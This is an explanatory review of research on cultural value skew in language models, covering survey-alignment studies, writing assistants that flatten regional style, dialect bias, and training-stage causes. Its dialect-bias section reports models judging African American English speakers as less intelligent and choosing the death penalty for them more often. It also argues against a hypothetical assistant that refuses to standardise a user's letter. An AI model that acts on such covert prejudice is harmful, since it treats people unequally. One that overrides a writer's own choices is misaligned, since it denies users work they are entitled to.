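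*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some models consistently lean further than others towards secular or emancipative values. The study used 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible actions, and varied the topic and the role that the model played. On average, 20 models chose the action coded as secular or emancipative 57 per cent of the time when acting as a user's agent, and 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of a model's values. But the models' rankings agreed across roles and topics more than chance would explain, as did the rankings of 11 of them across English and Russian. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

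This is encouraging, but the ranking could be stable because the researchers always showed the two options in the same order. Where they could classify the options automatically, the secular or emancipative one came second about nine times in ten, so a model that tends to pick the second option regardless of content would rank high every time. They report a pilot study that found no substantial effect of order, but its size and results are missing from their records. They also didn't reword the scenarios, the change that caused the most trouble elsewhere.

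### The same questions in other languages

Most of these experiments were in English. A model might express Turkish values when prompted in Turkish, since it learned the language from text that Turkish speakers wrote. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this idea with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They asked it, in the languages that survey interviewers had used in each country, how justifiable 13 acts are, from dodging a bus fare to abortion and political violence. They combined the answers into a score for each country and compared it with the survey answers from people there.

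The model's answers varied by language, but not in the way that moral views differ between nations. Its answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they understated the differences between Western and other countries. This happened mainly on questions about sexuality, abortion, divorce and euthanasia, where the answers in all languages clustered in the range typical of the West.

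The model's answers on other subjects followed different patterns. It condemned bribery and tax evasion more strictly than people in almost every country do. Surveys show little acceptance of political violence anywhere, but the model's answers on it varied widely between languages. The term "Western values" is a poor description of these two patterns, though it describes the earlier one well.

Some of the differences between countries were lost because the prompts didn't name a country, so models couldn't distinguish countries surveyed in the same language. Argentina and Mexico, both surveyed entirely in Spanish, received the same score as each other, and so did Egypt and Iraq. This doesn't explain why prompts in languages spoken mainly outside the West also produced Western answers about divorce.

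### Everyday choices and personal advice

Surveys ask for opinions, whereas most users want help with something. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four reasonable answers from different cultures, with 12 cultures in total. The researchers rotated the answer order, so a tendency to choose the first or last answer can't explain the results.

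When the prompt said nothing about the user, British and American answers together made up 35 per cent of the choices, after correction for how often each culture appeared, compared with 17 per cent if the 12 cultures had equal shares. Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian answers made up 3 per cent each, compared with an equal share of 8 per cent.

All the questions were in English, which is a clue about who is asking, and models in the CROQ study mostly followed such clues. A preference for British and American answers could therefore be a reasonable guess about the user. But English is also Nigeria's official language, and Northern Nigeria tied for last.

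Telling models where the user lived and that the user wanted something locally appropriate helped less for the cultures the models had neglected. With that information, they chose the Northern Nigerian answer only about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice. In a separate test without a location, Arora and colleagues added a one-line fact about each of the four answers, and the choices hardly changed. They conclude that the preference is deeply entrenched, which may be true, but facts about all four answers gave the models no particular reason to switch.

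*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares models' advice with national survey scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other models rated each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata rescaled the survey scores to the same range. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

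The subtraction is hard to justify. In the arranged marriage case, it compares a model's rating of advice with the public's view of divorce, and a 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales. The Japanese result could also have a simpler explanation than stereotyping. Japan had the highest survey score of the ten countries, so a model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice could score below the Japanese public.

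The difference between topics is more informative. The advice was strongly individualist about marriage and women's careers, but the advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys. A model's advice may favour both independence from parents and caution towards employers, a combination that a single scale from collectivist to individualist doesn't describe well.

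### Values in real conversations

All these studies use prompts that researchers wrote. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of real use, *Claude's values across models and languages*. It draws on 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

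The method has four steps:

1. Group the 3,307 values found in an earlier study, such as "encouragement" or "accuracy", into 339 broader ones.
2. Have Claude label which of the 339 appear in its side of each conversation, and which the user expressed.
3. Find which values tend to occur together, and use these patterns to reduce the 339 to a few axes.
4. Compare average positions on the axes across models and languages, with adjustments for the task, the topic and the user's own values.

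This produced four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution (delivering a polished, confident result). Together they capture 15 per cent of the variation between conversations. Languages differed most on warmth against rigour. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more challenges to assumptions and requests for evidence.

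Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may form different impressions of the plan's quality because the answers frame the assessment differently.

The study does not establish the cause. Claude has much more training text in some languages than in others, and it might learn a drier manner in a language represented mostly by professional writing. Anthropic also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms and nobody has yet asked their speakers what they want.

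One way to approach that second question is to return to the business plan and imagine that its sales forecast is unrealistic. If both speakers learn this, and the Hindi answer is only gentler, the difference is one of manners, like the choice of an honorific. If only the Russian speaker learns it, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice, and a model that spares people criticism because of their language is treating them as less able to take it. Average positions on an axis can't distinguish these two cases, so someone would have to compare the content of the answers each language gets about the same plan.

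The results have other limits. The four axes leave out 85 per cent of the variation, and a company was studying its own product. Claude also did the labelling, so part of the gap could arise if it labelled ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth. Unlike the survey studies, though, this one used real conversations and no forced-choice questions.

### Would matching the average show respect?

Under the distance formula, a model gets a perfect score when its answers equal the national average. Suppose that half the people in a country rate divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it at 10. The average is 5.5, so a model that always answered 5 or 6 would appear very well aligned even though nobody gave either answer. Real countries are rarely split so evenly, but most of the variation in values is within countries rather than between them.

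Models already seem to understate such differences, both within countries and between them. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models answer as people from a given country, their answers vary much less than those of real respondents. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models also place nearly all countries close together, near the middle of each scale.

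A model can match a population's average answers and still exaggerate how closely people's opinions are linked. Libovický also checked how strongly answers to different questions go together. In real surveys, people who want a larger role for religion are somewhat more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home, but plenty of people hold one view without the other. The Mistral setup that best matched American averages linked its answers much more tightly than Americans do (an overall score of 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people). Its simulated Americans were therefore close to stereotypes, because one opinion predicted the others too reliably.

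Whether the average is the right target depends on what the user asked for. If a student asks what Pakistanis think about obedience in children, the answer should use survey results. A fair answer would also mention that Pakistanis are about evenly divided on whether obedience is an important quality. Reporting that division respects the people being described, including those in the minority.

Advice is different because the person asking may not share the majority's view, and may be asking for that reason. A Nigerian woman who wants to leave her husband already knows what most of her neighbours think. A model that infers her values from her nationality treats her as a typical Nigerian and, in Darwall's terms, fails to take her own claims seriously.

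On some questions, moving closer to the group's average would also harm some of its members. One of the ten measures on the map is whether homosexuality is justifiable. In a country where most people say it is "never" justifiable, a model that matched majority opinion would score better on cultural alignment, and would tell a gay user that his relationships are wrong. That puts the group's majority ahead of his equal standing within the group, which the UNESCO declaration's limit on appeals to cultural diversity is meant to prevent.

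The Western default is still not neutral. If a religious user explains that she wants her parents' blessing before she marries, and the model treats this as a problem to overcome, it condescends to her in much the same way. It could instead take her reasons as given, help her act on them and mention drawbacks she may not have considered. No position on the map corresponds to doing this well, because it depends on listening to the particular user, which survey questions don't test.

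## Do AI writing tools erase the way people write?

A writing assistant influences users more directly than advice that reflects someone else's values, which they can ignore, because its words go into text they send under their own names. If people in different countries all accept the same wording, their writing may become more alike, and readers will attribute the change to the writers.

### Essays about food and festivals

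*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment on this question with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the 118 participants to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and the writer could accept it by pressing Tab.

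Indian participants used the suggestions more. On average, 53 per cent of their text came from the model, compared with 42 per cent for Americans. Cliff's delta was 0.27, which means that in a random pairing of an Indian text with an American one, the Indian text would be 27 percentage points more likely to have the larger AI share than the smaller one.

The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans, but the full results are less clear. With suggestions, Indians took 35 per cent less time per task and Americans 30 per cent less, and the two reductions did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). Indians did worse only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted (delta = 0.27). This ratio is misleading because writing speed includes words typed by hand. If someone types 0.30 words per second and each accepted suggestion adds 0.02, the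 ratio is 0.36/3 = 0.12 with three suggestions and 0.42/6 = 0.07 with six, even though every suggestion helped equally.

The researchers also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5 per cent against 59.4) and treat this as a large effect. But their test treated 100 random resamples of the same data as new observations. The resampled figures varied by four to five points, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. Overall, the evidence that the tool helped Indians less is weak.

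The evidence about style is better. Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity between Indian and American texts on each topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To see which group had changed, they compared the aided writers in each country with the unaided writers in the other. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the Indian one may be larger partly because Indians accepted more suggestions. The significance tests also overstate the certainty, because they treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

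Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that with some embedding models, similarity scores mostly reflect text length. The essay study made a single comparison using a commercial embedding service, and Liu and Shu rated none of the five studies they found with a similar design as at risk of this problem. The essays were also of similar length in all four groups.

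In a second test, which doesn't rely on average similarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the embedding of the text. It was right for 90.6 per cent of unaided texts and 83.5 per cent of aided ones, so most remained recognisably Indian or American. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60.0 per cent, close to the 55 or so that always guessing "Indian" would have scored. There were only 65 aided emails, but the result makes sense because an essay about Diwali contains the word "Diwali" however much help the writer had, whereas a request for leave shows its writer's origin mainly through how it is written. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the change, because a grammar checker found no significant fall in errors in the Indian texts.

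One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An aided writer described Diwali, partly in the model's words, as "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Aided writers praised biryani's "rich flavors" but left out the regional recipes and side dishes that unaided writers mentioned. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three aided Indians and no unaided Indians named sushi as their favourite food, but these numbers are too small to prove much about changed tastes.

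### Newer models and other countries

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that a locally built model doesn't solve the problem. Indian writers received suggestions from Sarvam-M, a model developed in India, and their essays were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than essays written with GPT-4o (similarity scores of 0.575 and 0.559). When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling the model that its user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it described the food with the cliché "spices that tell a story". The study may not be an independent replication, because the unaided and GPT-4o groups are the same size as in the first study and could be the same people.

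*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the original tasks for 149 new participants and again found that Indian participants relied on the AI more than American participants did.

In the most informative newer experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For each of the other two, they could edit a complete draft. One draft was direct and the other was indirect and apologetic, and the drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

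Without help, Japanese writers used significantly more of these markers than Americans. The direct draft reduced the Japanese count by 3.7 per 100 words, and the indirect draft raised the American count by 4.9. Drafts in a style close to the writers' own changed either count by about half a marker or less. Americans' writing also shifts when the draft is in an unfamiliar style, so the influence isn't limited to Western wording.

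Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, which is true but follows almost automatically from how much of the draft people kept. Between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails kept its style, and the size of the shift was roughly the distance between that style and the writer's own. It is more surprising that people so seldom changed the style back.

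The shifts in ordinary use are probably smaller. The researchers chose the drafts with the greatest contrast, and one of the direct drafts was originally a reply to an English prompt. The models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese (10.5 markers per 100 words, against 7.8 in English), so a Japanese user would often get a draft closer to their own style. The analysis also left out everyone who hadn't requested both drafts, including 36 per cent of the Americans.

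### Rewriting regional English

Navneet and colleagues examined what happens when a model rewrites a finished text, as with the Indian email. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian and 539 in American English as a baseline. They compiled 108 regional markers. Some are vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to bring forward), and some are grammatical, such as "discuss about". Others, which linguists call pragmatic markers, express politeness or social position, like "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah". The researchers had five small open models rewrite every text with three prompts. In the baseline prompt, they requested text that was "more professional & grammatically correct".

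The study's main measure is the identity erasure rate (IER), the share of markers in a text that the rewrite loses:

IER = (M_original − M_output) / M_original

In the paper's example, an email contains "Kindly do the needful & revert back", which has three markers: "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back". If the rewrite keeps only "revert back", the rate is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. The rate is undefined for a text without markers, because the formula would divide by zero.

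The table counts individual markers under the baseline prompt. Each could disappear five times, once per model.

| Type of marker | Chances to disappear | Times it disappeared | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | 990 | 708 | 71.5 |
| Grammar | 830 | 467 | 56.3 |
| Vocabulary | 1,300 | 482 | 37.1 |
| All | 3,120 | 1,657 | 53.1 |

The 53.1 per cent is a better guide to what happens to a regional expression than the overall rate of 10.26 per cent in the abstract, which readers could easily take to mean that nine markers in ten survive. The lower figure is an average over texts and over all three prompts. The prompts explain little of the gap, since the baseline prompt alone averages 11.56 per cent. The more likely cause is that the average counts texts without markers as zeros. According to the paper, these texts are excluded, but the sample size implied by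 its statistical test matches all 1,490 texts. The whole collection also has only 624 markers, so at least 327 of the 951 non-American texts contain none.

Even that figure has no baseline. The list contains no American expressions, so the study can't establish whether a model removes "do the needful" more readily than "touch base". Asking for professional prose changes a lot of wording in any variety of English. The contrast between politeness and vocabulary is stronger evidence because it holds within the same texts. It may arise because a model can replace "kindly" with "please" and keep the request, whereas unusual nouns and verbs often carry information that the rewrite has to keep.

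The models' average rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. But Qwen's rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals (0.59 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.86 for Mistral). It kept the markers but apparently changed or added other things, so it isn't clearly the better editor.

Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced erasure by 29 per cent. Texts without markers don't distort this figure, because they count as zero with or without the request. If the removal of individual markers fell by the same proportion, the models still removed about 38 per cent of them despite the request.

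Some of the apparent improvement may also be superficial. In Mistral's rewrites, the preservation prompt increased what the researchers call false preservation, where a word stays but loses its social function, from 8 to 23 per cent. The erasure rate counts these cases as successes. It is hard to tell how serious they are, because in the paper's example "kindly" precedes an instruction both before and after the rewrite. Someone from an Indian office might be able to say whether the second "kindly" still expresses deference, but Navneet and colleagues didn't ask speakers of any of the three varieties to judge the results. The same doubt applies to their most effective remedy, which made models copy tagged markers and cut the erasure rate by 47 per cent on 200 texts. Copying keeps the word, but the word may no longer suit the rewritten sentence.

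### When a model judges the writer

Writers who keep their own way of writing may be judged more harshly if a model reads the result. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studies African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. It adapts an old method from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. In a prompt that doesn't mention race, a model reads either "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or "I am so happy..." and predicts what the speaker is like.

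The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The older models linked African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant", and across all the models the associations most resembled stereotypes white Americans reported in 1933. When the prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives. Training on human feedback had apparently suppressed open prejudice without removing covert prejudice. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that the bias wasn't just a response to non-standard writing.

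Newer models still show this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate dialect and standard versions of tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw each tweet separately, they favoured the standard version on nearly every trait, rating it 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations more articulate. When DeepSeek saw both versions together, its gaps grew by an average of 52 per cent, which matters because employers compare applicants. Naming the dialect in these side-by-side prompts widened the gaps further for two of the models, so the politeness towards named groups that Hofmann and colleagues found isn't reliable.

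The standard versions were translations by paid workers and may have been tidier than the original tweets, which weakens the comparison. That could explain some of the difference on "articulation", but it less obviously explains the lower ratings on intelligence. The same preference can also enter training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to give lower scores to text in African American English.

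### What if the writer wants standard English?

Many people ask for standard English because it helps them. Hofmann and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of African American English earn less than peers who speak standard English, and that landlords turn callers away because of how they sound. An applicant who asks a model to standardise a cover letter is responding sensibly to this kind of discrimination. If the tool refused in order to protect the applicant's heritage, it would put the group's way of speaking ahead of the applicant's decision about their own letter.

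This is a strong argument against the view that assistants should always preserve regional forms. But it justifies only the changes that writers want, and these studies mostly don't show which changes those are. Navneet and colleagues used texts from sources such as the Enron email archive and Twitter, written by people who had never asked for a rewrite. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of the suggested text people kept, not whether they liked the result.

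A change is clearly chosen when the writer knows what will change and could easily choose otherwise. "Put this into American business English" meets that standard. "Make this more professional" may not, because a writer in Delhi may not expect it to change "kindly", which is probably professional in a Delhi office. Autocomplete offers suggestions the writer hasn't requested. Writers can refuse them, and participants in the first experiment refused about 88 per cent, but people don't always experience this as a decision. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

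Gao and colleagues showed some participants a chart of the AI's supposed answers to 15 survey questions before they wrote. On average, these participants used 20 per cent less AI text than those who saw no chart, with reductions in both countries. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so the chart may just have reminded people that the tool had a slant. Participants may also have guessed from it what the researchers hoped to see. Still, the result suggests that some of the reliance was habit and not a considered preference, because a notice about the model's values should make little difference to writers who keep its wording only because they prefer it.

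The recipient also matters. The Indian office worker might want to replace "kindly do the needful" in a message to a client in Ohio but keep it in one to a superior in Delhi. A model given only the sentence has no information about the recipient, but it could flag its change to "kindly" and let the writer decide.

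## Where in training does the skew come from?

A writing assistant that replaces "kindly" with "please" learned to do so at some stage of its training. Developers collect web pages, discard most of them, cut the remaining text into pieces, train a network on it and then adjust the network's answers. Any of these steps could favour some cultures over others. Researchers have counted the collected text fairly carefully, but have seldom shown that a particular choice about data changed how a model portrays a people.

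### How much text each language has

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6 per cent of pages, compared with 1.3 per cent for Turkish, 0.7 per cent for Persian and 0.65 per cent for Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026) reports much smaller shares for Kyrgyz (0.013 per cent), Tagalog (0.010 per cent) and Khmer (0.009 per cent).

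Such figures for English are disputed. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) accounts for sites that publish in several languages and finds English on only 22 per cent of pages across a million of the most visited sites. But the web's true composition matters less for training than what developers collect and keep.

Developers keep very different amounts of non-English text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 30 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. English makes up 55 per cent of it, compared with 78 per cent of FineWeb, another open collection. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), languages other than Chinese and English make up 4 per cent of the pretraining data for a trillion-parameter model. The 18 languages the paper lists are all European, East Asian or South-East Asian.

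A tiny share of a training corpus can contain plenty of text. A language with 0.01 per cent of a 30-trillion-token corpus has 3 billion tokens. Irish has about this share of the data behind *MrBERT* (2026), a multilingual model. It accounts for 638 million of the 6.1 trillion tokens, while English has nearly 6,500 times as many. If a book takes about 100,000 tokens, the Irish text would fill more than 6,000 books.

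The content of that text may matter more. In up to 25 of the smaller collections that Oepen and colleagues assembled, many of them in African languages, over half the documents come from biblical websites. A model could learn a language's grammar from translated scripture but little about how its speakers hold weddings or greet elders. The language labels can also be wrong. Fluent readers who checked samples found that most of the text labeled Bosnian was Serbian.

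A language's share of a corpus is also a poor guide to how much the corpus contains about the people who speak it. Tagalog ranks low partly because people in the Philippines mostly write online in English. Persian isn't especially scarce, since it has more pages than Arabic. A lack of Persian text also can't fully explain the models' failures with taarof, because the larger models did far better when prompted in Persian.

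### What filters remove

Raw web pages include a lot of spam and abuse, so developers filter them. A blocklist removes any text containing a listed word. A quality filter is usually a small classifier that keeps text resembling a trusted source, often Wikipedia or OpenWebText. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted.

Data filters don't affect all groups equally. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues that linked the filtering of C4, a widely used corpus, to a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* summarises two later results. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, and Lucy and colleagues (2024)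 found that quality filters often exclude whole communities and subjects.

A filter that selects for Wikipedia-like prose would probably keep an encyclopaedia article about Indian English and discard Indian office emails that say "do the needful".

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of English pages from Common Crawl. They identified the people each page mentioned, sorted them by gender and origin, and measured how many sentences about them each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives results for a blocklist and the two quality filters.

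| People mentioned | Mentions per sample | Blocklist: removed (%) | Wikipedia filter: removed (%) | Web-text filter: removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 2.3 | 15.1 | 44.6 |
| Western women | 22,185 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 33.1 |
| Post-colonial men | 15,272 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 42.6 |
| Post-colonial women | 5,292 | 3.0 | 11.2 | 33.4 |

They conclude that filtering makes vulnerable groups less visible, and women most of all. That holds for the blocklist, but both quality filters removed more about men than about women. Most of the imbalance by origin was already in the crawl. Post-colonial people account for about 16 per cent of the mentions before filtering and, if mentions disappear at the same rate as sentences, about the same share after any of these three filters.

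The experiment covers text about people well known enough to appear in Wikidata, a public database. It doesn't measure whose writing survives filtering, so it is compatible with the older finding about wealthy areas. Dialect is probably the more sensitive case. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how 16 filters affect African American Language, some of which use a language model to rate each document. If the rating models share the dialect prejudice Hofmann and colleagues found, those filters would tend to discard writing in African American Language, though this is an inference.

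A filter might not change the finished model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. It tested them on pairs of English sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference.

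Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Removing Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50 on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because scores on the first test varied by 3.94 points across a separate set of ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

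### Tokenisers and translated text

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens. It learns its vocabulary from a sample of text, so common English words often stay whole while words in other languages break into fragments. Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, compared parallel sentences and found that Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser.

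Users who pay by the token pay more to send the same message in a language that needs more tokens, and less of a long document fits into the model's input. Token counts also overstate how much text there is in such a language. If it needs four times as many tokens as English for the same content, 3 billion tokens of it contain only as much as 750 million tokens of English.

Boisnard also argues that heavy splitting helps make models treat Moroccan Arabic as a faulty version of standard Arabic, and so erase what is distinctive about it. That may be right, but counting tokens can't show it, because Moroccan Arabic also has much less written text, which could have the same effect. To separate the two, an experiment would have to train the same model on the same text with different tokenisers.

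Developers who lack text in a language can translate some into it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), the largest open pretraining corpus for many of Europe's smaller languages, offers 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from one sample of 155 million English documents. Training on this corpus would expose a model to far more Finnish, for example, but much of that text would reflect how English-language websites describe the world. The translation program also has to infer any honorifics, because the English doesn't specify them. These are reasons to expect a cultural effect, but measuring it would require comparing such models with ones trained on text by native writers.

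### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues also tested more than 780 versions of models saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the bias score rose most sharply within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The score then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

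They think the model learns stereotypes as it learns which words go together. To test this, they calculated how often the words in each stereotype occur together in the corpus, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Suppose "Italy" appears in 1 per cent of passages and "lazy" in 0.1 per cent. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.001 per cent of passages. If they appear together in 0.004 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is positive. Where the corpus linked a group more strongly to the stereotyped word than to its opposite, the models also tended to prefer the stereotype. This pattern appeared after about 2,000 training steps and persisted. It is only a correlation, but it held in two model families after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length.

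The finding suggests that developers who want to remove stereotypes should start with the pretraining data. But it covers only stereotypes in English. An assistant's manners, or the country it picks as an example, could come from a different stage of training.

### How post-training can narrow answers

Post-training can make a common answer more common without changing which answer is most likely, an effect called sharpening. For example, a base model asked for a wedding custom from anywhere might name country A 40 per cent of the time, and countries B, C and D 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The last column shows each share raised to the fourth power, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 100.

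| Country | Before (%) | Fourth power of the share | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.0256 | 72 |
| B | 30 | 0.0081 | 23 |
| C | 20 | 0.0016 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |

Country A had a plurality and now has a near-monopoly, while D has almost vanished. This is an illustration of sharpening and not a measurement of any model, and the fourth power is an arbitrary choice. There is a plausible way for a power to arise, however. In the ideal case, preference training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model gives each answer y a probability of

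p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the people ranking answers lean slightly towards familiar ones, the score might rise with the answer's original probability, say r(y) = a × log p_old(y). Then

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + a/β)

and a/β = 3 gives the fourth power. A mild taste for the familiar can therefore have a large effect when the penalty is weak, even if nobody ranking the answers prefers A's culture to D's. Sharpening can also happen with no training at all. Programs that choose words from a model's predictions have a "temperature" setting, and for a one-token answer a temperature of 0.25 has exactly the effect shown in the table.

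Real models' outputs do sometimes narrow. In the CROQ study, OLMo 3 7B named Japan far more often after supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training. This can be consistent with the flat bias scores in the OLMo 2 models, because the bias score counts only which of two sentences is more probable, and sharpening leaves that order unchanged. A model's score could stay the same while the stereotype became much more frequent in the stories it writes.

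In safety research, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a bias towards harmless options across the same sequence of training stages in two OLMo models. The bias stayed flat in the chat model through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at direct preference optimization, but it never appeared in the reasoning model. The chat model had learned from comparisons between chat replies, and the reasoning model from comparisons between a strong and a weak reasoner's work.

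Preference training can give a model a new tendency, and the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the method. If the same is true of culture, cultural skew depends heavily on who ranks the answers. But developers deliberately train models to be harmless, while a preference for "please" over "kindly" would more likely be a side effect.

### Inside the model

Some researchers look for cultural skew in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, introduce a method called CultureScope, which has three steps:

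1. Ask the model a question, such as where people from Greece like to go on holiday within the country. In the paper's example, it answers "Zakynthos".
2. Copy the activations behind that answer into a second prompt, which makes the model list related cultural knowledge.
3. Discard items that have little to do with the question.

The example list for Greece includes Rhodes and Crete, but also Istanbul. To measure how far one culture's knowledge turns up under another's name, Yu and colleagues give each item k a distinctiveness score for each culture y:

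X(k, y) = max(0, observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected count is how often the item would appear if it had no special link to any culture. The flattening score from a target culture to a source culture adds up the target's distinctiveness scores for every item that is also distinctive of the source. If a Korean board game appears 8 times for Korea where 2 would be expected, it scores (8 − 2)²/2 = 18. If the game is even slightly over-represented for China too, all 18 points count towards flattening Korea into China.

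Yu and colleagues report both flattening and Western dominance in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found less of both for cultures with few digital resources, probably because the models had learned so little about them. A low score for flattening or Western dominance can therefore reflect a lack of information about a culture.

The flattening score has weaknesses. Neighbouring cultures do share food and games, so some overlap is correct. The score is also a total rather than a proportion, so cultures with many distinctive items have more chances to score highly. In the English results for Llama 3.1, the flows towards the United States and Britain were relatively weak, so the case for Western dominance has to rest more on other tests. In one of these, models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly tended to choose culturally biased options.

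In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic and half as a Chinese one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the assigned nationality from the model's activations. At layer 18 of 35, the probe was 96.8 per cent accurate in cross-validation. Yet they found no significant differences between the nationalities in the grammar and vocabulary of the complete texts.

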